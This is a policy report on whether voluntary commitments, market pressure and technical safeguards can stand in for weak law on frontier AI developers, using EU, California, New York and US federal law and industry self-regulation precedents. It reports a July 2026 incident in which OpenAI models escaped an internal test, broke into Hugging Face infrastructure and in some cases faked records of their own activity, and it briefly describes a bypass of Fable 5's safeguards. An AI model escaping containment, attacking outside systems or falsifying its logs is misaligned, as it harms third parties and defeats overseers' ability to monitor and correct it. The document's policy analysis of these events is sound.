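# Do Norms, Markets and Technical Design Make Up for Weak Law on Frontier AI?

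## What can constrain an AI developer besides law?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models write software, do research and operate computer systems with little supervision. They can also help users commit fraud or break into networks, and the victims may never have dealt with the developer.

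Laws that bind frontier AI developers came after their models and cover only part of what the developers do. Meanwhile, developers have made promises to governments, published safety policies, competed for customers and investors, and built safeguards into their products. Some people who study AI policy think such constraints can replace law, while others think they work only when backed by law.

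### Lessig's four constraints

The usual classification of these constraints comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. In *The Laws of Cyberspace* (1998), a conference talk, Lessig argued that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Law threatens punishment after the act. Social norms do too, but the community, rather than a court, punishes through disapproval or exclusion. Markets regulate through price. Architecture is the physical or technical setting in which people act. For example, a wall blocks the view, a building without a ramp keeps out wheelchair users, and a website requires a password. Lessig developed the scheme for legal scholars in a journal article, *The New Chicago School* (1998).

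All four constraints apply to AI. Law includes California's SB 53, which obliges frontier developers to report certain incidents but, as Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the state no authority over whether a model goes on sale. Norms include the voluntary safety commitments that the White House secured from leading AI companies in 2023. No statute required these public promises, but a company that breaks one risks its standing with peers, the press and its own staff. Market pressure comes from a business customer who moves to a rival after a security failure, or an insurer who raises the premium. Architecture, called technical design from here on, includes filters that stop a model from helping with a cyberattack.

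Technical design differs from law and norms in its timing. Law and norms punish after the act, while design, like a price, constrains at the moment of acting. Lessig's example in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) is a brick wall, which stops people from walking through it instead of punishing them afterwards. In AI, the developer usually designs the constraint. A filter limits users, but the company that wrote it can loosen it at any time. Technical design binds the developer itself only where someone else controls the technology, and the obvious candidate is the advanced chip. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes proposals to embed a small processor in each chip that would track its location and security status. Ball also points out that design can fail completely with open-weight models, because anyone can download the trained parameters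 and can often remove the safeguards with very little computing power.

Lessig's main point was that the four constraints have to be considered together: "Any one alone cannot represent the effect of the four together." His example was children's access to pornography. In a shop, law, norms and price all keep children from buying it, and all three rely on a feature of architecture: a child cannot easily pass for an adult. The internet of 1995 hid the customer's age. Much the same laws and norms applied there in principle, but they lost most of their effect because nobody could tell which customers were children. Frontier AI has a similar problem, because an expectation that developers test their models before release has little force if no outsider can see whether they did.

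Law can also act through the other constraints. In another of Lessig's examples, a government that wants less smoking can ban it, tax cigarettes, pay for advertisements against it, or limit the nicotine. The ban works directly, while the tax works through the market, the advertisements through norms, and the nicotine limit through the design of the product. So governments often don't have to choose between law and markets, or between law and norms. For example, a statute that forces a company to publish its safety record may have most of its effect through the company's reputation.

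### Substitutes and complements

Lessig observed that the four constraints may complement each other or compete, but he did not develop the distinction. Here, a private constraint is a substitute for law if it achieves what a law would, so that adding a law changes little. It is a complement if it works better, or works only, when a law is present.

People discussing whether private constraints "work" often confuse whether a constraint changes what a developer does with whether it changes the odds that a legislature acts. Evidence on one question does not settle the other. A voluntary pledge might improve conduct a little and also persuade lawmakers that they can wait, an effect called crowding out. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, from a policy organisation that favours a larger role for private oversight, warns of this effect. A pledge might equally do nothing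 for conduct and still give legislators a text to copy.

The same penalty can be a complement in one setting and a substitute in another. Suppose a developer gains 10 by skipping a safeguard, such as a round of testing that would delay a release. If outsiders find out, the developer loses 20 in reputation, plus a fine of 5 if there is a law. The developer cares only about money, so it keeps the safeguard when the chance of exposure times the total penalty is more than 10.

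| Situation | Chance of exposure | Expected loss of reputation | Expected fine | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure law, little outside scrutiny | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | Skips the safeguard |
| Disclosure law with a fine | 0.7 | 14 | 3.5 | 17.5 | Keeps it |
| No disclosure law, close outside scrutiny | 0.6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | Keeps it |

With little scrutiny and no law, the developer's expected reputational loss is 4, so it is better off skipping. A disclosure law raises the chance of exposure to 0.7. The expected fine of 3.5 would still be too small on its own, but together with the reputational loss it comes to 17.5 and the developer complies, so law and reputation are complements in this case. If journalists, staff and outside researchers already expose 60 per cent of lapses, the expected reputational loss is 12 without any law, which is enough to make the developer comply.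 A new law would not change that decision, so reputation substitutes for law.

The fine adds very little deterrence. At an exposure of 0.7, the expected reputational loss is 14, which already exceeds the gain of 10. A fine without better disclosure would fail, since the expected loss would be only 0.2 times 25, or 5. The result depends mainly on whether exposure is above or below one half before the law takes effect, because at one half the expected loss from a reputational penalty of 20 equals the gain.

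Finance offers a similar real case. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied British enforcement announcements between 2001 and January 2011. Regulators then said nothing in public until a case was over, when they released the finding and the penalty together, so the fall in a firm's share price could be linked to a single piece of news. Of 341 cases, the study kept the 40 that involved listed companies, after excluding any with leaks, unclear amounts or other interfering news. The reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine. It was unrelated to the size of the fine and smaller for larger firms. These results fit the example rather well, although investors were reacting to an official finding of misconduct, which carries more weight than a press report or a rumour.

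For AI, the chance of exposure can depend on the wording of a statute. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the duty depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and it has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. LawAI suggests that the legal uncertainty may partly explain this. A disclosure law may therefore raise the chance of exposure much less than its drafters intended.

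### The case for relying on soft law

Soft law covers standards, codes of conduct, certification schemes and pledges that set expectations a government cannot directly enforce. Adam Thierer is its most persistent advocate in American technology policy. His *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) builds on the "pacing problem", the growing gap between technology that changes quickly and legal systems that change in small steps. Formal rulemaking takes months or years, by which time the product that prompted it may be off the market. An earlier paper, *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022), adds that by the time legislators understand one technology, another is displacing it on the agenda, and that rules tend to stay unchanged once they exist. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey in which 68 per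 cent of US federal regulations had never changed since their adoption and another 17 per cent had changed once. This is weaker evidence of a problem than it appears, because the survey covers regulations on every subject and some unchanged rules may still work.

Ball gives a better example from AI. Several laws and proposals defined frontier models by a threshold on some characteristic of the model. Developers then found that further training after the main run could add a great deal of capability, and many of the thresholds would have missed the resulting "reasoning" models even though these were plainly at the frontier. But Ball's remedy is to regulate the company instead of the individual model, which is an argument for better law.

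The other half of the case is that regulators in highly technical fields depend on the companies they oversee for information and tend to defer to them, even without corruption. Ball adds that government agencies adopt new technology late, which is a problem if overseeing AI requires using it, and that legislatures underfund even the programmes they like. The US bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has had support from both parties but still lacks the money and computer systems it needs. Voluntary standards avoid some of these problems. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is otherwise unfavourable to them, but grants that they let companies try different ways of meeting a goal, pursue aims other than minimising legal risk, and follow one approach across several countries.

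Others also distrust new AI statutes, but for different reasons. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislatures cannot gather the scattered and changing information they would need, that the largest firms will shape whatever rules emerge, and that the general law of fraud, contract and negligence already covers most harms. This argument mainly supports having judges apply existing law after the fact, and only incidentally supports industry norms. *Governing Hyperobjects* goes furthest, arguing that AI is too vast and dispersed for conventional regulation to contain and proposing rules that technical systems enforce automatically. Yet it concedes that any particular AI system in operation is easy to locate and regulate. Frontier developers are not hard to find either, since there are few of them and they have offices and bank accounts.

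The claim that law is slow is also somewhat overstated. American state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) in *Mapping AI Policy*. The bills covered subjects from deepfakes and biased decision systems to rogue AI. Legislatures can evidently act quickly when they want to, although we can't tell from these totals how many of the laws bind frontier developers. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, objects more fundamentally that legislators need not write every rule into a statute, because law can also set up systems that produce rules, such as a register of frontier models. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them,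 so that the technical methods can change without new legislation.

Most defenders of soft law still rely on some hard law. Thierer writes that soft law operates "in the shadow of hard law", with product recalls, deceptive-practice claims and liability suits in reserve. Ball wants private oversight bodies, which a statute would have to authorise and which companies would join in return for protection from some lawsuits. Thierer also makes an exception for irreversible or catastrophic harms, where restrictions in advance are easiest to justify. Those harms are what make frontier models a special case, so his exception covers much of the dispute.

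### The case against

The simplest objection is that nobody can punish a company for breaking its word. Rost tests six systems of AI oversight against requirements from political theory. One requirement is accountability, which means that outsiders can see the conduct and that some body can demand an explanation and impose consequences. Rost finds all three conditions missing for the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. When Anthropic revised its framework in May 2025, outside observers thought several commitments were weaker than before, and no external body could object. Rost rates the voluntary system as failing four of six requirements, the worst result among the six systems. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement and that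 these companies have spent more on safety than any law required.

*Beyond Training* (2026) arrives at a similar ranking from the technical side. It assesses how well 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use, after training, would fare in four political scenarios. Industry self-regulation is the weakest of the four. It strongly supports one mechanism, gives some support to twelve, is irrelevant to four and blocks three. The blocked mechanisms need a trusted outsider to certify what a company reports about itself. This result follows partly from the definition of the scenario, which rules out an independent certifier. Still, it indicates that companies can set standards for one another without a government but have trouble vouching for one another.

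The other objection concerns who bears the harm. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and because the price does not include it, neither buyer nor seller has a reason to avoid it. Armour and colleagues found the large reputational losses only when a firm had wronged its own customers or investors. When the victims were outsiders, the announcement had no effect on the share price. If the reputational loss in the example above is zero, even the disclosure law fails, because the fine would have to rise from 5 to more than 14 before the safeguard paid for itself. Victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack will often be outsiders. Ball, who is skeptical of central regulation, accepts that any sound system must make developers bear at least a meaningful share of such costs. Private insurance for these costs also depends on law, because, as Fathom points out,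 insurers cannot price the risk until the law settles who is liable.

### What evidence could decide

If private constraints substitute for law, developers under a new statute should behave much as they did before it, and much like developers it does not cover. If private constraints complement law, conduct should improve once the statute takes effect, most of all at companies that already had a reputation to lose. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing firms with one another, the same firms before and after a law, and places with different laws.

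The study of the White House commitments scored 16 companies on 30 indicators each, using public information up to the end of 2024. The scores can show which signatories did more, but not what effect signing had, because every company in the sample had signed, and those that chose to sign may already have been the careful ones. The scores also measure what a company publishes, which may differ from what it does.

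It is hard to isolate a law's effect by comparing a developer's conduct before and after it, because the developer's models, rivals and investors also change from year to year. Companies may change course months before an expected law, so the "before" period may already reflect some of its effect. A disclosure law increases the number of incidents that outsiders hear about, which can make a company look worse even if its conduct has improved.

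A law's effect on frontier developers is hard to measure by comparing places with and without the law, as economists often do with neighbouring states. These developers sell the same models nearly everywhere, and Rost notes that their safety policies apply identically in every jurisdiction. If a developer changes its testing to satisfy California or Brussels, users in Texas get the change too, so researchers can't use Texas to see what would have happened without the law. There is also no similar group of frontier developers unaffected by any such law. There are only a handful of these companies, and they watch one another closely and hire one another's staff.

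Rost faces the same problem when comparing systems of oversight. The most capable AI systems have the weakest institutions around them, and six cases are too few to separate the effect of capability from the effect of weak institutions. British finance between 2001 and 2011 allowed a cleaner test because a legal rule kept each investigation confidential until a single announcement. AI has no comparable rule, so researchers have to look for narrower evidence, such as a company rewriting its safety framework within days of a rival's release, or reporting an incident only to the regulator that requires it.

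## How much binding law do frontier developers face?

The main statutes aimed at frontier developers are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They mostly require companies to disclose what they do. The RAISE Act had not yet taken effect in early December 2026. The United States has no general federal AI statute, but in June 2026 the federal government used export controls to force Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide. Until then, those controls had applied to AI almost entirely through chips.

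### Three statutes

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" (presumed above 10^25 operations in training) | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train; the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Largely the same companies as in California |
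| Main duties | Document the model; if it poses systemic risk, also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Start date | Duties: 2 August 2025. Fines: 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
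| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State Attorney General | State Attorney General |
| Largest penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, while California could fine the same company at most $1 million per violation, or about 0.005 per cent of its turnover. New York's legislature passed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before signing the bill. Fines this small can hardly deter a frontier developer, so the state laws depend mostly on how disclosure affects a company's reputation.

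The EU act also goes further in substance. Providers of the riskiest models have to reduce the risks they find, and the Commission can ask a provider to restrict or recall a model and can fine providers that don't comply. California has no such power. Curl and Rozenshtein nevertheless think that SB 53 and RAISE, which have similar requirements, are beginning to work as a national standard for catastrophic AI risks.

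A Code of Practice spells out the EU duties in detail. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act in some other way. Signatories get easier treatment. According to LawAI, the Commission has said that it will focus on checking whether they follow the code, and that they can count on "increased trust". The code differs in this respect from the promises that companies made to the White House in 2023, which no statute backed.

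The EU's rules for general-purpose models have kept to their timetable better than the rest of the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but it proposed no change to the start dates for general-purpose models. The original timetable was generous, though. For the first year the rules were binding, but the Commission had no power to fine anyone for breaking them, and models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

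### Would these laws have covered the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office, but it is unclear whether the law required it to.

The AI Act's reporting duty depends on its definition of a "serious incident". Legislators wrote that definition for AI systems, meaning finished products with a particular use, and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The definition lists four kinds of harm: death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI finds that the breach could plausibly count only as harm to property. "Property" here appears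 to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

The Commission has tried to close this gap by interpretation. Its guidelines count "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice contains similar wording. Neither document binds a court. There is also some doubt about whether they cover attacks by a model or only theft of the model. LawAI thinks they cover such attacks, because the guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example, and a model that copies itself out of a secure environment is both the attacker and what is stolen.

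Even if the definition fits, the act must also apply to the model involved. It generally covers only models on the EU market, and an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks the duty to report arises more naturally from Sol's involvement, and argues that a report about Sol would then have to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident.

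LawAI's reading is a persuasive account of the reporting duty's purpose, but a company with good lawyers could contest it. In July 2026, the Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for doing so.

SB 53 covers the breach even less well. It has four categories of "critical safety incident", and according to LawAI, three require physical harm to have already occurred. The theft of a model or a loss of control over one counts only if someone is killed or injured. The catastrophe category starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only where this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked records of their own activity, which comes close to this. A developer would still have to decide for itself whether the risk had materially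 increased, and it has little incentive to conclude that it had.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the internal model exceeded the computing threshold of 10^26 training operations. Even when a report is due, the developer has to give only the date, a "short and plain" account of what happened, its grounds for reporting and whether internal use of the model played a part. SB 53 does not authorise the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

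In response, California's executive order N-9-26 instructs state officials to recommend amendments, including a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover breaches like this one. LawAI wants a definition based on observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. This would remove most of the developer's discretion.

### The federal position

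The federal government has spent much of the past year trying to limit the state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous and to make some federal broadband money conditional on states not having them. A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

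Congress could override state AI law. The White House (2026) asked it to do so in March, proposing a "minimally burdensome national standard" and no new federal body to regulate AI. States could keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, but they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". SB 53 and RAISE regulate AI development, so the proposal would clearly override them. Congress has not passed such a law.

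The federal government moved closer to oversight of its own after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, the White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework". Under it, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

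The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might cover too few models, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The criteria concern only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify on the ground that it could help someone make a biological weapon. The order also instructs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but that affects criminals far more than developers.

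### The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days after the order, the government took a far more drastic step. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

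Accounts still differ on how serious the bypass was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both sides. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass made a working cyber weapon possible, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor, already known and within reach of other public models. It later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but its claim is specific enough that others with the Amazon report could check it.

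Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

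The letter relied on a power that lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein notes this was the first time the government used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and considers the legal authority plausible on its face.

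Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China. Yet the letter covered all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. More fundamentally, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export only if the company "releases" it. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, but does not see the model's parameters or source code. In 2016 the bureau itself explained that potential access to a technology is not a release.

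The government's best reply is that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation that Anthropic has often warned about. But the same regulations exempt compiled software, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If selling a program isn't a release despite that possibility, a chatbot's answer probably isn't one either, despite the possibility of distillation. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

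No court has settled the question in this case. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the control on 30 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). By then Anthropic had already regained permission to offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to their respective users on 1 July.

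Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time but also rejects harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. No statute requires any of this. Anthropic offered it after losing its best products for 18 days, shortly before a planned stock market listing. Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the listing.

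### Licensing without a licensing law

Conner (2026) calls the resulting arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October. He had made the case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that although no single step amounts to licensing, the steps together do, because the government now determines the standards a new model must meet, who gets early access and when it may be released to the public.

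The handling of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is his best evidence. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under restriction, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch and changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release, and OpenAI went ahead the next day. The government never invoked a legal power over GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor's models restricted when it received the request.

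Critics with different politics agree with this description. The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often opposes the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also called the June order a "de facto involuntary" approval regime, on the day OpenAI limited its launch. The label overstates how settled the arrangement is. A normal licensing system applies to every company and has published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. The evidence here is one formal order against one developer and one informal request to another. "Approval at the government's discretion" would be more accurate, and this may be worse for developers than a licence, since they cannot know in advance what will satisfy the officials.

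The administration completed its AI evaluation framework in early August but has kept it secret. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, wrote to the president asking him to publish it. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. After the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued, the government handed over 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House declined in early November to produce the key documents. Conner notes that outsiders therefore can't establish which models the framework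 covers, who has seen it, or whether a developer that takes part may still share its models with foreign governments.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not have created mandatory licensing without an existing or new statute to authorize it, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. That may be right about a formal scheme, but a court can act only if someone sues and the dispute lasts long enough for it to decide. A developer that needs federal goodwill has good reason to comply instead of suing.

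Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein notes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, with protection against political favouritism, days before the letter arrived, which suggests the position was not just a reaction to it.

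### How far behind is the law?

The delay depends heavily on what one measures. ChatGPT's release is a reasonable starting point for the statutes because it prompted the EU to add general-purpose models to the AI Act.

| Event | Date | Government response | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | November 2022 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 32 months |
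| ChatGPT's release | November 2022 | SB 53 takes effect | January 2026 | 37 months |
| ChatGPT's release | November 2022 | European Commission can fine model providers | August 2026 | 44 months |
| ChatGPT's release | November 2022 | RAISE takes effect | January 2027 | 49 months |
| Mythos announcement | April 2026 | Voluntary federal framework, with no statutory duty | August 2026 | 4 months |
| Fable 5's release | 9 June 2026 | Commerce Department's directive | 12 June 2026 | 3 days |
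| Hugging Face breach | July 2026 | California considers a wider reporting duty | No duty yet | Still open |

Three to four years is a long time in this industry, but Thierer's pacing problem is only part of the explanation. The EU's testing duties and SB 53 were both in force before Anthropic announced Mythos and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their definitions did not clearly fit those events. Even if California had enacted SB 53 two years earlier, it would have had no right to a report on the breach, because the law's drafters defined a reportable loss of control as one that kills or injures someone.

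The remedy depends on how the law is weak. No federal law governs testing before release, and only Congress can pass one. The EU's duties were not backed by fines for their first year, a gap that closed in August 2026, at least on paper. Poor definitions are easier to fix than either of these, if someone has the authority to update them. LawAI recommends letting California's Office of Emergency Services add new categories of incident by regulation, so that the state doesn't have to pass a new statute each time models do something unexpected.

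The Commerce Department's directive does not fit any of these groups. It was fast and fully effective, but it rested on an uncertain reading of a law written for other purposes, and neither Anthropic nor its competitors could have predicted it from published rules. It also makes private constraints harder to judge on their own. A developer that let federal testers examine a model before release was plausibly following industry norms or its own policy before 12 June 2026, but one that has done so since then may have been acting out of fear of another directive.

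## What happened when other industries regulated themselves?

Self-regulation is easier to judge in older industries, where it has run for years. In one case, more than a thousand companies stayed out, so they can be compared with those that joined. The best evidence comes from American chemical makers, from industrial plants that promised to police their own compliance with environmental law, and from the inspection body that nuclear utilities set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

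### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and in polls most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

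The codes covered over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves once a year and submitted the result with their chief executive's signature, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so by the time researchers studied the programme.

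King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which larger plants have had to report their emissions since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms and ran to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but members owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

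The firms that joined were dirtier than comparable firms that did not, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant in a stricter model that compares each firm only with itself, but few firms joined or left during the period, so that model had little to compare. King and Lenox are cautious about saying that membership slowed improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

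They also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' fell less than 2 points faster. The gap is smaller when plants are compared instead of firms, with roughly 13 points for non-members' plants and 6 for members'. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so an association that published only the total could have presented Responsible Care as a success. Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

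A programme without penalties can attract weak performers, a problem economists call adverse selection. A clean company gains little from joining because it can already point to its own record, but a dirty one gets a badge that makes it harder for outsiders to tell the two apart. Membership also works as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a company can argue that it was following accepted practice. And since nobody checks, the dirty company can adopt the codes on paper and change very little. Economists call this moral hazard, because firms relax once they are in. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds the problem of free riding, in which the whole industry suffers when one firm fails, and this tempts each firm to leave the effort to others. Dirty firms also had a more legitimate reason to join, since they had the most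 to learn from the others.

The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Responsible Care may also have helped indirectly, by turning campaigners' attention to companies outside it. And the codes covered worker safety and emergency planning as well as toxic emissions. Still, the trade association later replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report said the research had directly helped improve Responsible Care.

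### When do companies keep a promise to police themselves?

King and Lenox compared companies inside and outside one programme. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) asked why some companies keep their promises to regulate themselves and others do not. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see whether those that had made this commitment later complied better.

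Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

Surveillance helped while explicit threats did not, plausibly because regular inspection makes neglect risky for every firm, including rivals who might otherwise undercut a careful one. By contrast, a firm that makes a promise to escape a particular penalty has what it wanted as soon as the regulator accepts the promise. On this evidence, the commitments Anthropic made to the US government in the summer of 2026, after losing two models to an export-control directive, are the less reliable kind.

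The result for poor compliers is evidence against relying on voluntary programmes alone. Responsible Care attracted disproportionately many weak performers, and Short and Toffel found that weak performers are the least likely to change. They conclude that self-regulation is a useful tool but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". Self-regulation may work even less well for AI, because the plants in their sample already had to obey a detailed federal statute, whereas many of frontier developers' promises concern conduct that no statute covers.

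### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The most cited success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission concluded that utilities had to do more than obey the regulations, and urged them to write and enforce their own stricter standards. The utilities founded INPO in response. The standard account, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), draws on well over 100 interviews. It describes the industry's earlier safety practices as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change. The title refers to the utilities' discovery that an accident at any one plant could ruin them all.

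INPO has no legal authority over its members. It inspected each plant about once every 17 months and judged plants against standards above the legal minimum, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. Some inspectors work for other utilities. INPO gives each plant a numerical grade, which it shares with the industry's leaders but not the public. Chief executives must attend a meeting to discuss the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The chairman of American Electric Power told the magazine that he was always clear about what was happening at his company's nuclear plant, but less so about two of its coal-fired units.

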